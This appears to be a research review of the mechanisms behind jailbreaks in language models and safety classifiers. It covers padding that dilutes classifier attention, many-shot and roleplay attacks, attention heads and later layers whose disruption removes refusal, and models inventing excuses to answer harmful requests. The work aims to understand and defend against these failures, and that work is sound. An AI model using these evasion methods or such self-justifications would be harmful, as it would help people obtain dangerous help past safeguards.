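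A classifier assigns one score to the answer "unsafe" and another to "safe", then gives the answer with the higher score. For harmful samples, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six classifiers as the padding grew. In several of them the lead often became negative, so they classified harmful text as safe. When the researchers repeated the harmful text instead of padding it, attention to it did not fall and the lead did not shrink systematically.

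Attention, score and recall remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length, which suggests that they do not merely decline together as inputs get longer. Two interventions on inputs of 8,000 words or more gave stronger evidence of a causal link. Letting the classifiers see only the harmful passage raised recall from 48% to 70%. Showing them an equal amount of padding instead lowered it to 24%, so removing text did not help unless the harmful part remained. The classifiers flagged that 24% without seeing any harmful text, so some flags at long lengths may be false alarms.

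The other intervention increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of attention heads that focused on it most consistently. Multiplying that attention by eight raised recall by 6 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. The selected heads evidently contribute to the verdict, but their weak attention explains only a small part of the loss of recall.

### Many-shot contexts and smaller chunks

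Dilution is a poor explanation for failures in many-shot contexts, because harmful examples fill the text. These contexts are more like the repeated-text inputs, on which classifiers did fairly well.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested the six classifiers on 320 many-shot prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged all of them at its strict setting, and PolyGuard flagged nearly all. Llama Guard 3 and two Nemotron classifiers from Nvidia flagged 75% to 81%. YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 11%, but 88% of its outputs contained no readable verdict. The researchers attribute this to the examples, which overrode its output format. A chat model asked for a verdict in a many-shot context could fail the same way.

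Average recall fell from 93% on the shortest prompts (about 4,000 words) to 39% on the longest (nearly 60,000 words). Harmful content made up a high share of the prompts at every length, so length itself and broken output formats are more likely causes than dilution.

A simple remedy is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classify each one separately, and flag the whole input if any chunk looks harmful. All six classifiers flagged every many-shot prompt this way. This is limited evidence for the method, because nearly every chunk of such a prompt contains harmful text and the test included no harmless prompts. It also doesn't show whether the classifiers recognized the final request as harmful.

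Across five sets of long inputs, splitting the text into chunks improved the main detection scores by an average of 22 points, but it also raised false alarms on the Wikipedia test from 17% to 29%. In 32,000-word inputs, the classifiers flagged 75% of the harmless samples when using 64-word chunks, compared with 35% when using 512-word chunks.

Chunking would probably help much less with the scattered requests that Fu and colleagues studied, because no chunk would contain the whole aim. An escalation context has the same problem if the last message makes sense only together with earlier turns.

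### From classifiers to chat models

A classifier's failure is only indirect evidence about a chat model, because they are different models with different training. A classifier also judges a whole text, while a chat model has to find the request and respond to it. A wrong verdict also doesn't show that the information is gone, as Google DeepMind's probes on long Gemini inputs illustrated.

Dilution affects chat models much less than the classifiers, at least when the request is explicit. The 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested were safe 95% of the time when an explicit request appeared within 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. The classifiers flagged only 25% of harmful samples in texts of 32,000 words (roughly 43,000 tokens). Part of the difference may come from the final question, which directed the chat models to the inserted material.

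Padding can also affect chat models and classifiers in opposite ways. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), harmless text on the same topic as the request weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals more than unrelated text did, but most of the *LongGuard* classifiers did slightly better when the padding was on the same topic. In the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as random padding grew, the opposite of what we would expect if padding simply diluted the harm.

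Still, some of the mechanism is probably shared. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's relative attention to a harmful request fell as its own harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Chen, Wu and Hu also compared their six classifiers with the general models that developers had built them from, including Llama-3.1-8B. Mostly the same attention heads picked out the harmful passage in both. In the longest inputs, these heads' attention to the passage was 1.8 to 5.3 times as high in the classifiers as in the general models.

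Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be even more prone to dilution than the classifiers built from it. But weak attention from the last token doesn't erase information at the harmful passage. The hidden states there could still encode the harm, even if too little of that information reached the position where the model begins its answer.

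## Where does the harm signal stop affecting the answer?

When a jailbreak leaves the harmful request in plain words, the harm signal seems to fade mostly between the request and the start of the answer. The clearest evidence comes from roleplay prompts, which are far shorter than long jailbreak contexts. Other experiments trace the failure to particular attention heads, or to layers in the second half of the network. Many of these experiments edit the model's internal states and check whether it refuses, so they are better evidence about causes than probes are. Only one of the four studies in this section included many-shot contexts, and it didn't report separate results for them.

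### From the request to the start of the answer

A roleplay jailbreak surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions about how to respond. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four of these jailbreaks and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The models refused 41% to 99% of harmful requests without roleplay, depending on the model and the set of requests, but 0% to 10% on average with it.

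Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart, and both went into the same wrapper. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones. They call the result the contrast. Anything that the wrapper adds equally to both kinds of request cancels out. If $r$ is the contrast without roleplay and $\delta$ is the contrast with it, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

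leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the contrast keeps its full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. Computed over the tokens of the request, the score is *harmfulness retention*. Computed over the template tokens just before the answer, it is *refusal transfer*.

Suppose the contrast at the request is (3, 4) without roleplay and (2, 4) with it. Retention is then (2 × 3 + 4 × 4)/25 = 0.88. If roleplay shrinks the contrast at the start of the response from (4, −3) to (1, 0), transfer is 4/25 = 0.16.

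The real scores were not far from these invented ones. The table gives the ranges across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the last quarter of their layers:

| Requests | Retention, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The low transfer scores are partly expected. Without roleplay, the models refuse these harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, so the original contrast at the response start includes the difference between refusing and answering. When roleplay succeeds, the model answers both, so that part of the contrast has to disappear. Transfer was also well below 1 when the model still refused, so a weak contrast at the response start doesn't guarantee an answer. But some of the groups of requests that the model still refused were tiny,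 and one contained a single request.

Retention is the more informative score. The models stopped refusing even though the contrast at the request retained at least three quarters of its original strength.

However, the order of the text makes this result easier to achieve. The response instructions come after the request, so they cannot change the request's hidden states. Yet adding them to the persona and scenario raised the share of harmful answers from 51% to 80% in these three models. Part of the wrapper's effect on the answers therefore could not have lowered the retention score.

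In a many-shot context, the harmful examples all come before the request and can all affect its hidden states. The roleplay result would carry over only if retention stayed high under this much heavier exposure. The researchers' formula would work well for testing this because it already compares harmful and harmless requests after the same text.

A short system message could also have affected the scores for Llama and Qwen, since it came with the plain requests but not the roleplay prompts. Gemma had no system message in either condition and still showed the same pattern on AdvBench, with a retention of 0.80 and a transfer of 0.11.

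### Restoring refusal at the response start

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the response-start states without changing the prompt. In what they call a repair, they added back the part of the contrast that roleplay had removed:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - \delta),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state at one layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With some settings, refusal rose to 100% among requests that the model had stopped refusing under roleplay. In the opposite test, they removed or reversed the original contrast in plain harmful requests, and up to 96.8% of these no longer drew a refusal.

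These figures come from a search over many layers and strengths, using the same requests that supplied the contrasts. The researchers treat the figures as a guide to promising layers. They later kept their settings fixed and tested narrower edits on 258 other requests, although 230 of those had appeared in earlier stages of the project.

One of the narrower edits shifted the response-start states towards their average for prompts without the scenario. In Gemma, this lowered the rate of harmful answers by 72 percentage points but raised the refusal rate for matched harmless requests by 87. In Llama, the rate of harmful answers fell by 55 points and the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 34. An edit can evidently restore refusal without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

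The edits therefore show that the states at the response start help control refusal. They don't show that information about harm normally travels there from the request, or that roleplay blocks it on the way. The researchers likewise call the pattern "not an identified transfer mechanism".

They didn't try a repair in a long context. There is some reason to expect one to work, because the refusal example that Chen and colleagues appended after many-shot prompts also acted only on later tokens. To be useful, though, a repair would have to leave harmless requests after the same examples unaffected.

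In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers traced the scenario's effect partly to a few attention heads. For each request, they recorded the outputs of three heads in layer 15 at the start of the response without the scenario, then substituted those outputs when the scenario was present. Harmful answers fell by 56 points (95% interval, 50 to 63). Substituting the outputs of random groups of other heads had no comparable effect. The opposite substitution raised harmful answers by only 21 points, so these heads explain only part of the scenario's effect.

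It is also unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing one. But swapping the heads' outputs between two wordings of the same instruction to analyse a scenario also changed how often the model gave harmful answers, so the heads may be reacting to wording.

### Heads that fail and heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues tested a different set of jailbreaks and found that a group of early attention heads contributed less to refusal, while many heads in the middle layers stayed active. From about 10,000 attempts on each model, they obtained 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. Each pair contains a refused request and a successful attack.

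The researchers started with the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each attention head adds to it. For each head, they compared the distributions of these contributions for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attacks. If two distributions shared less than half of their area, they counted the head as responding differently to those two kinds of prompt.

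| Model | Heads analysed | Similar response under attack | Suppressed under attack | More active under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

The last three columns include only heads that distinguished refused harmful requests from harmless ones. About two thirds of these heads in Llama-3, and about half in Llama-2, responded to the attacks much as they did to the original requests. Most of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while those that became more active were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

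To test whether the suppressed heads matter, the researchers weakened their contribution to refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Weakening eight heads this way was enough to make Llama-3 answer 95% of the requests it had previously refused, and Llama-2 answer 82%. Weakening about 20 randomly chosen heads rarely had this effect. In a smaller check on Llama-3-70B, it took about 40 heads to produce a similar result.

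The researchers caution that although suppressing these heads is enough to make refusal fail, real attacks may also work in other ways. The roleplay study supports this caution, since it found influential heads in layer 15. But the two searches barely overlapped. Yin and colleagues analysed Llama-3 only up to layer 12, while the roleplay researchers concentrated on layers 10 to 15 and two much later ones, so neither group could have found most of what the other did.

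The activity that remains in the middle layers may also be a poor measure of whether the model recognizes the request as harmful. Under attack, this activity was 28% weaker than for the original requests in Llama-3 and 44% weaker in Llama-2. The researchers measured contributions to a refusal direction, so the remaining activity may be part of the refusal signal, a harm signal or a mixture of the two.

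The study's analysis of individual tokens raises a more serious doubt. The suppressed heads and the more active heads responded almost identically to the words of the harmful request. But the text of the attack lowered activity in the suppressed heads and raised it in the more active ones, by about 1.5 standard deviations each. The extra activity could therefore mean that the model has detected a jailbreak template, whatever the request inside it. Testing a harmless request in the same template would settle this, but the study didn't include that test.

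The researchers also built a detector from heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts. It often caught jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, however, it labeled only 42% of deliberately difficult harmless prompts as harmless, so it too may respond to alarming surface features.

This study mixed many-shot contexts with other attacks. Its account holds for many-shot contexts only if a long run of ordinary-looking dialogues suppresses the same early heads that the other attacks suppress. Repeating the comparison on the many-shot pairs alone would test this, if there are enough of them.

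### Failures in later layers

The harm signal can also reach the last token of the prompt without producing a refusal. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of these, FlexiDepth, is a version of Llama-3-8B that can skip any of layers 17 to 32. On a set of jailbreak prompts, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the full model.

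Probes trained at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts at the last input token reached an AUROC of 0.946 by layer 16. FlexiDepth cannot skip any layers before then, so the damage from skipping must occur after the harm is already detectable.

For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the prompt had a positive "danger margin" at layer 20 (the probe placed it on the harmful side of its boundary). The count seems to come from FlexiDepth, although Li and Harris don't say so explicitly. They also don't report how many of the 200 prompts drew a harmful answer in total, so the 62 cases could be most of the failures or a minority of them.

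The interventions show more clearly that later layers matter. Running all the skipped layers while FlexiDepth processed the prompt cut its harmful answers from 42% to under 10%. Running them only while it generated the answer left the rate at 36%, so skipping layers during prompt processing caused most of the harmful answers.

The effect of restoring a single layer varied widely. In a test where FlexiDepth initially gave harmful answers 50% of the time, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 22%. Restoring layer 32 had no effect.

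The outcome rarely depended on a single layer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, but another 170 refusals didn't change. Restoring one later layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one combination.

These results conflict with the roleplay study less than they may seem to. A probe can use any direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but the transfer score measures only the separation that remains along the original direction. The transfer scores also came from different layers, in the last quarter of the network. Harm could be readable at the last token in layer 20 but have little influence by layer 28.

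None of the experiments used a long context, and an ordinary model doesn't skip layers. For the findings to apply to long jailbreaks, many harmful examples would have to disrupt the later layers in some other way, while leaving the request's harmfulness readable in the middle ones. Researchers could test this in a full model by fitting a probe at each layer on harmful and harmless requests that follow the same examples, then editing the later layers to see whether refusal returns.

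### Harm that reappears in the answer

Some jailbreaks, such as the rewording and code attacks that Chua and colleagues tested, weaken the harm signal itself before the answer begins. Their persona attack did not weaken it, and this difference was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona and rewording attacks left moderate to high levels of both signals.

Different jailbreaks may stop the harm signal from affecting the answer at different points. The persona result is consistent with the roleplay study. With the other two attacks, the harm signal is already weak at the request, so a repair at the start of the response would have little harm information to pass on.

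For some attacks, the signal returned once the model was writing. To measure this, the researchers computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of answers:

$$d_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful answers}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless answers}}, \qquad d_{\text{refusal}} = \bar h_{\text{refusals}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful answers}}.$$

Each $\bar h$ is an average hidden state. Since the models normally refuse harmful requests, the researchers removed the refusal direction to obtain the harmful answers.

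Answers to the persona and rewording attacks scored about as high on harm as other harmful text. Answers to the code attack scored lower, but still above harmless answers. The researchers conclude that a model recognizes harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognize that the request was harmful.

This recovery doesn't establish that the model still recognizes the request as harmful, because once the model has written part of a harmful answer, the signal may reflect that text rather than the request. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where the signal peaked, which shows that it rose at some point but not that it stayed high. The refusal score rose too in the persona and rewording attacks, but the model kept answering, so a high refusal score evidently doesn't mean that the model will refuse.

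None of the three attacks used a many-shot context or a long conversation. The harm signal may recover much less in escalation contexts, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probes scored the same harmful answer as less harmful when it followed earlier turns. The signal would recover there only if the words of the answer raised it despite those turns.

### Training the two signals to rise together

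Chua and colleagues used these findings to design HARC, a form of fine-tuning that makes the harm and refusal signals rise together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the hidden state at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ the similarity between the refusal direction and the state just before the answer. For a harmful request, training minimizes

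$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

with $m$ set to 0.5. The loss is zero only when both similarities are at least 0.5. A request with a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1, roughly the persona pattern, has a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Training then pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{refusal}})$, which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

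The full objective applies this loss twice and adds two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{CE}}.$$

$L_{\text{prompt}}$ is the loss above, and $L_{\text{answer}}$ is its counterpart for the first 32 tokens of the answer. $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes changes in the model's predictions on harmless requests, and its large weight protects the model's general abilities. $L_{\text{CE}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

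On four types of jailbreak, HARC lowered the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. The average also fell in Llama-3.1-70B, from 0.618 to 0.064. The researchers call this score the attack success rate, but their appendix defines it as the average of a judge's 1-to-5 harmfulness ratings, rescaled to 0–1. It would therefore fall if answers became less harmful, even if the model refused no more often.

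This success is a good argument that the original model had a usable harm signal. Training included none of the attack prompts in the tests. If the trained model refuses a new jailbreak while still answering harmless requests, something in its hidden states must separate the two. If the jailbreak had erased every trace of harm, the training would have had no signal to use. The researchers also write that the method strengthens "an existing recognition signal" rather than building one from scratch.

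The loss complicates this argument because it raises the harm similarity as well as the refusal similarity, and no term makes one depend on the other. The trained model may therefore recognize harm in prompts where the original did not. A cleaner test would freeze the harm signal and train only its link to refusal.

Ordinary refusal training also accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers added the parts of the loss one at a time and tested each version on three of the attacks. They also measured how often it refused harmless prompts from XSTest:

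| Training | Llama attack score | Llama harmless refused | Qwen attack score | Qwen harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Plus prompt loss | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Plus answer loss | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

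Refusal examples and the KL term together produced about 70% of the full reduction in attack score in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The losses on the two signals produced the rest. Using both losses did not lower the attack score further than the better one alone, but the full version refused the fewest harmless prompts. This is encouraging because a model that simply refused more often would have done worse on XSTest. However, XSTest contains plain questions, and the models were not tested on harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats, so they may have partly learned to refuse the format.

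The code attack was the hardest to stop. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This fits the idea that HARC needs an existing harm signal, because only the code attack suppresses both signals at the prompt.

The researchers' explanation for this is less convincing. They argue that the loss has almost no gradient on such prompts because their hidden states are nearly at right angles to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine similarity $c$ with respect to the hidden state $h$ has size $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\lVert h\rVert$, which is largest at right angles. The code prompts weren't in the training data anyway. A simpler explanation is that what the model learned from plainly worded requests didn't transfer to requests written as code.

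The researchers did not test HARC on many-shot contexts or long conversations. It would work there only if the model's state on a harmful request after hundreds of examples stayed close enough to the states seen in training for the learned response to apply. In escalation contexts, the harm signal seems to change form, so directions computed from single prompts could miss it.

Another result suggests that many-shot contexts might be a hard case. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning a HARC model on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo its protection. If examples in the context act like temporary fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues propose, a many-shot prompt with 256 harmful examples might do the same. But that account is unproven, and an example may affect a model much less in the context than in training.

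We could find out with little effort by running HARC models on many-shot prompts, using the same examples before harmful and harmless requests. If the models refused only the harmful requests, some usable information about harm must have survived the long context. If they answered both, the result would be harder to interpret, because the harm signal might have disappeared or only moved away from the directions that HARC trains.

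## Does a surviving harm signal mean the model disregards it?

If a harm signal survives a long jailbreak context and the model answers anyway, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew what it was doing. The argument runs like this:

1. A probe reads harm in the hidden states at the end of the request.
2. If a probe can read the harm there, the model recognizes it.
3. The model gives a harmful answer and does not refuse.
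4. A model that recognizes the harm and still answers has gone ahead in spite of it.

So the model knew that the request was harmful and went ahead.

Experiments can establish both the probe reading and that the model gave a harmful answer, but the absence of a refusal does not show that an answer was harmful. In Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay tests, models refused prompts that combined a scenario with a persona about as often as those that combined a scenario with response instructions (23.6% and 23.7%). But they gave harmful help 50.5% of the time with the persona and 65.8% of the time with the response instructions.

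The other two premises are assumptions. A probe may detect information that the model never uses, and a model may recognize a harmful topic without treating it as wrong to answer.

### Readable does not mean used

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The wording of an explicit harmful request reveals the harm, so the hidden states probably do too. A successful probe also shows that a simple classifier can extract this information. But later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues warn.

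Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B to judge statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's hidden states as sums of simpler features, and identified which features the probe relied on and which ones the model's answer was sensitive to. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists.

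Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Still, much of what a probe uses can evidently have little effect on the answer.

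The gap can be much wider. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved at many stages of training. In models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest copy tested. But pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun deliberately used a simple edit at one point in the network, so a different edit might have worked. Early in training, the larger models' outputs barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which suggests the probes found information the models had not yet learned to use.

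### The criterion of use

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three philosophical criteria for when an internal state represents a property rather than merely correlating with it. To represent harmfulness, a model's hidden states must carry information about it, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the states to misrepresent how harmful a request is.

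Harding tests use by intervention. Suppose $g$ is a probe for harm and $a$ is an edit to the hidden state $h$. The edit has to make the probe less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the probe gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful, the entropy is 0.08 bits. An edit that lowers the chance to 50% raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The inequality must hold for every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read harm, or the model might still have access to the information in another form. The edit should also leave other information, such as the topic of the request, almost unchanged.

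The model uses the harm signal if removing that signal makes its output worse in the expected way. A refusal that turned into a harmful answer would count, but a refusal that turned into gibberish would not. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier, simpler test by Elazar et al., who removed the direction a probe had found and measured the change in performance.

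In a long jailbreak, the model counts as using the harm signal if changing that signal, and as little else as possible, changes how it responds to the harm.

Removing the signal is least informative when a jailbreak has already succeeded, because a model that answers every harmful request can't refuse any less often. Harding notes more generally that it is less clear how much an output should degrade when the model had already failed. Researchers could instead study requests that the model still sometimes refuses, or look for other changes, such as a warning disappearing from the answer.

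When a model fails, Harding proposes editing its hidden state to move it towards the correct label. If the output improves as expected, the original state had misrepresented the input. This would be a good test of recognition failure when the harm reading is low, but there is little to correct when the reading is already as high as it is for the request alone. In that case, adding more harm signal might restore refusal, though this would show only that an unusually strong signal can overcome whatever was preventing refusal.

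Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, accepts similar conditions on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down can reliably end up in the wrong place, so failure does not require a faulty map. Similarly, a model could give a harmful answer because its later layers mishandle an accurate harm signal.

Yetman also objects to defining representation separately for each task. On Harding's account, a signal might represent harm for the task of answering short prompts but not for answering long ones. Yetman considers behaviour related to harm in general, so a signal that no longer led to refusal could still represent harm if it guided the model's answer when someone asked whether a request was harmful.

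*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses more permissive theories, on which carrying information may be enough for representation. On those theories, a probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly would be good evidence that the model represents harm, but we would still need to intervene on that representation to find out whether it affects the answer.

### Harmful topic, acceptable answer

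A model could recognize danger in a request and still treat answering it as permissible. For example, a question about a drug's lethal dose concerns something dangerous, but answering it may be appropriate when a toxicologist asks. Hundreds of examples of an assistant complying might lead the model to treat such answers as allowed in the conversation, and an apparent history lesson might make a question about weapons look educational.

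Some reasoning models write out judgments of this kind. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters after training on subjects such as mathematics and code. Without any jailbreak, these models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of harmful requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In many of the failures, the reasoning included an excuse that wasn't in the prompt, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional testing a shop's defences.

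More than 85% of the cases with such an excuse also contained a correct statement that the request was harmful. When asked separately, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This is strong evidence that the models recognized the harm, at least when they started to reason. But "went ahead in spite of the harm" is a poor description of a model that has written out why the request is acceptable.

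The harm signal may weaken during this reasoning. Yong and Bach report that it did so after the excuses in s1.1-7B, though their description of the signs in one worked example is inconsistent. Strengthening the signal just after an excuse made the model refuse again. A model could therefore recognize harm when it reads the request, produce an excuse while reasoning, and represent the request as less harmful by the time it answers.

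### Four explanations and what they predict

The same harmful answer can have different causes. The models that Kabir and Tiganj retrained all complied with nearly every harmful request, but their hidden states differed. Reinforcement learning kept the hidden states fairly close to the original model's in early layers and changed them mainly in later ones. Imitation training caused larger changes across the layers.

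At least four explanations could account for a model answering a harmful request after a long jailbreak context, and the table lists what each would predict. The probe column gives the gap in scores between matched harmful and harmless requests. In self-classification, the model classifies the request within the same context. Steering adds the harm direction at the request.

| Explanation | Probe at the request | Self-classification | Steering towards harm | Reminder to consider harm |
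|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not registered | Little or no gap | Mostly wrong | Refusal returns | Little effect, unless the model then works out the harm |
| Harm registered but not passed on | Clear gap | Correct if the question opens another route to the information | Little effect | Refusal returns if the reminder opens another route |
| Harm registered but outweighed by the pattern in the context | Clear gap | Mostly correct, though the pattern may distort the reply | Refusal rises with the strength of the steering | Refusal rises, but less after more examples |
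| Harm registered but judged permissible there | Clear gap | Request harmful, but answering acceptable | More warnings, or refusal if the judgment changes | Little effect, unless it rejects the excuse |

The reminder is the weakest of these tests because it could restore refusal under any of the explanations. Self-classification is more useful if the model is also asked whether an answer would be acceptable in this conversation. Without that second question, the test can't distinguish a model that judged the request permissible from one in which the harm signal never affected the answer.

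Steering experiments also need careful controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows this for attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful requests restored refusal every time. An average state from harmless requests did the same, so the effect did not depend on harm. Adding only the harm direction raised refusal to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

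Kwon also found some evidence that harm was outweighed in these attacks rather than disregarded. With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the other 29. Requests with stronger harm signals were somewhat more likely to be refused (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer), though differences in topic or severity might explain part of this result.

A many-shot context might outweigh harm in a similar way. The harm signal was bound to survive in the attacks that Kwon studied, but many-shot examples come before the request, so researchers would have to measure whether the signal survives there too.

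### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Two older hypotheses about jailbreaks, which Ball and colleagues credit to Wei et al. (2023), partly overlap with these explanations. Under *competing objectives*, a jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its other goals, such as following instructions and continuing text. Under *mismatched generalization*, safety training has failed to extend to something the model can do, such as reading an encoded request.

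The competing-objectives hypothesis resembles the case where the context outweighs the harm. A long run of compliant answers favours another, while safety training favours a refusal. However, this conflict could also lead the model to judge an answer permissible, so the hypothesis fits more than one row of the table.

Mismatched generalization can occur even when the model registers harm, because safety training can fail to generalize at more than one point. If a model learned to refuse mainly in short conversations, it might still recognize harm after 256 examples, but that recognition might not reliably lead to refusal. The two hypotheses explain why training might leave a weakness but don't specify where the computation fails, which is what the table covers.

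### Does "disregard" imply a choice?

A surviving harm signal need not mean the model disregards it. Disregard, as used so far, does not require a decision, just as a spreadsheet formula can disregard empty cells without deciding to. The last three explanations in the table all count as disregard in this sense.

The word "disregards" is useful because it distinguishes a model that still has the information that a request is harmful from one that has lost it, which matters to anyone building a monitor. It also implies very little about the mechanism, and the evidence so far rarely supports a more specific claim.

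The argument against saying the model disregards the harm signal is that "disregard" usually implies noticing something and being able to act on it. If the signal never reaches the part of the network that produces the answer, that part has not disregarded it. Words such as "knowing", which Wu and colleagues use for their recognition axis, encourage the same stronger reading. Yetman notes that some accounts of belief in language models require a representation to be accurate and coherent as well as used, and a probe reading doesn't establish accuracy or coherence.

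A harmful answer may involve little more than ordinary text continuation. In one of Kwon's controls, which used a version of the model without safety training, blocking attention to the supplied opening words reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. This version had no trained refusal to override, so the opening words evidently influenced the answer because the model was continuing the text.

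It is still reasonable to call the outcome "disregard", as long as the word isn't taken to explain why it happened. Claiming that the model knew the request was harmful and complied anyway requires much more evidence. The closest is written reasoning in which the model identifies the harm and then decides to proceed.

### Reading a set of results

Suppose researchers test a model after 128 harmful examples and get the following invented results:

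| Measurement | Harmful request | Matched harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score at the request | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Model calls the request harmful | 90% | 8% |
| Model says that answering is acceptable here | 12% | 95% |
| Refusals without intervention | 4% | 1% |
| Refusals with steering towards harm | 6% | 2% |
| Refusals with a reminder | 80% | 5% |

The two requests' harm scores differ by 4.6. If they differed by 5.0 without the examples, the context has barely reduced the gap. The model also gives the two requests very different verdicts, which a general bias towards calling everything harmful would not produce, so it almost certainly registered the harm.

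When asked, the model rarely responds that answering the harmful request is acceptable. This counts against the explanation that it judged the answer permissible, but doesn't quite rule it out, because the question might have prompted a judgment the model would not otherwise have made.

Steering can help test whether the examples outweighed the harm. Suppose the same steering raises refusals of a harmless request, sent alone, from 1% to 70%. The odds of refusal rise from 1:99 to 7:3, a factor of 231. If steering simply added weight toward refusal, it should multiply the odds by about the same factor after the harmful examples, raising refusals of the harmful request from 4% to about 91%. Those refusals rise only to 6%, so the idea that the examples simply outweighed the harm explains the result poorly.

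The remaining explanation is that the model registers the harm but does not pass the signal on. The researchers should first recompute the harm direction from requests that follow harmful examples, in case the old direction no longer matches the signal. If steering along the new direction raised refusals to 90%, it would be plausible again that the signal is outweighed. The reminder's success doesn't help distinguish between these two explanations.

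The researchers could also remove the harm signal at the request's tokens and ask the model again whether the request is harmful. If it then called the harmful request harmful only 10% of the time, the model would be using that signal to classify the request, even though the signal had little effect on whether it refused. If the figure stayed at 90%, the model's answer would have to depend on other information, such as a second copy of the signal or the request's words, which it could read again.
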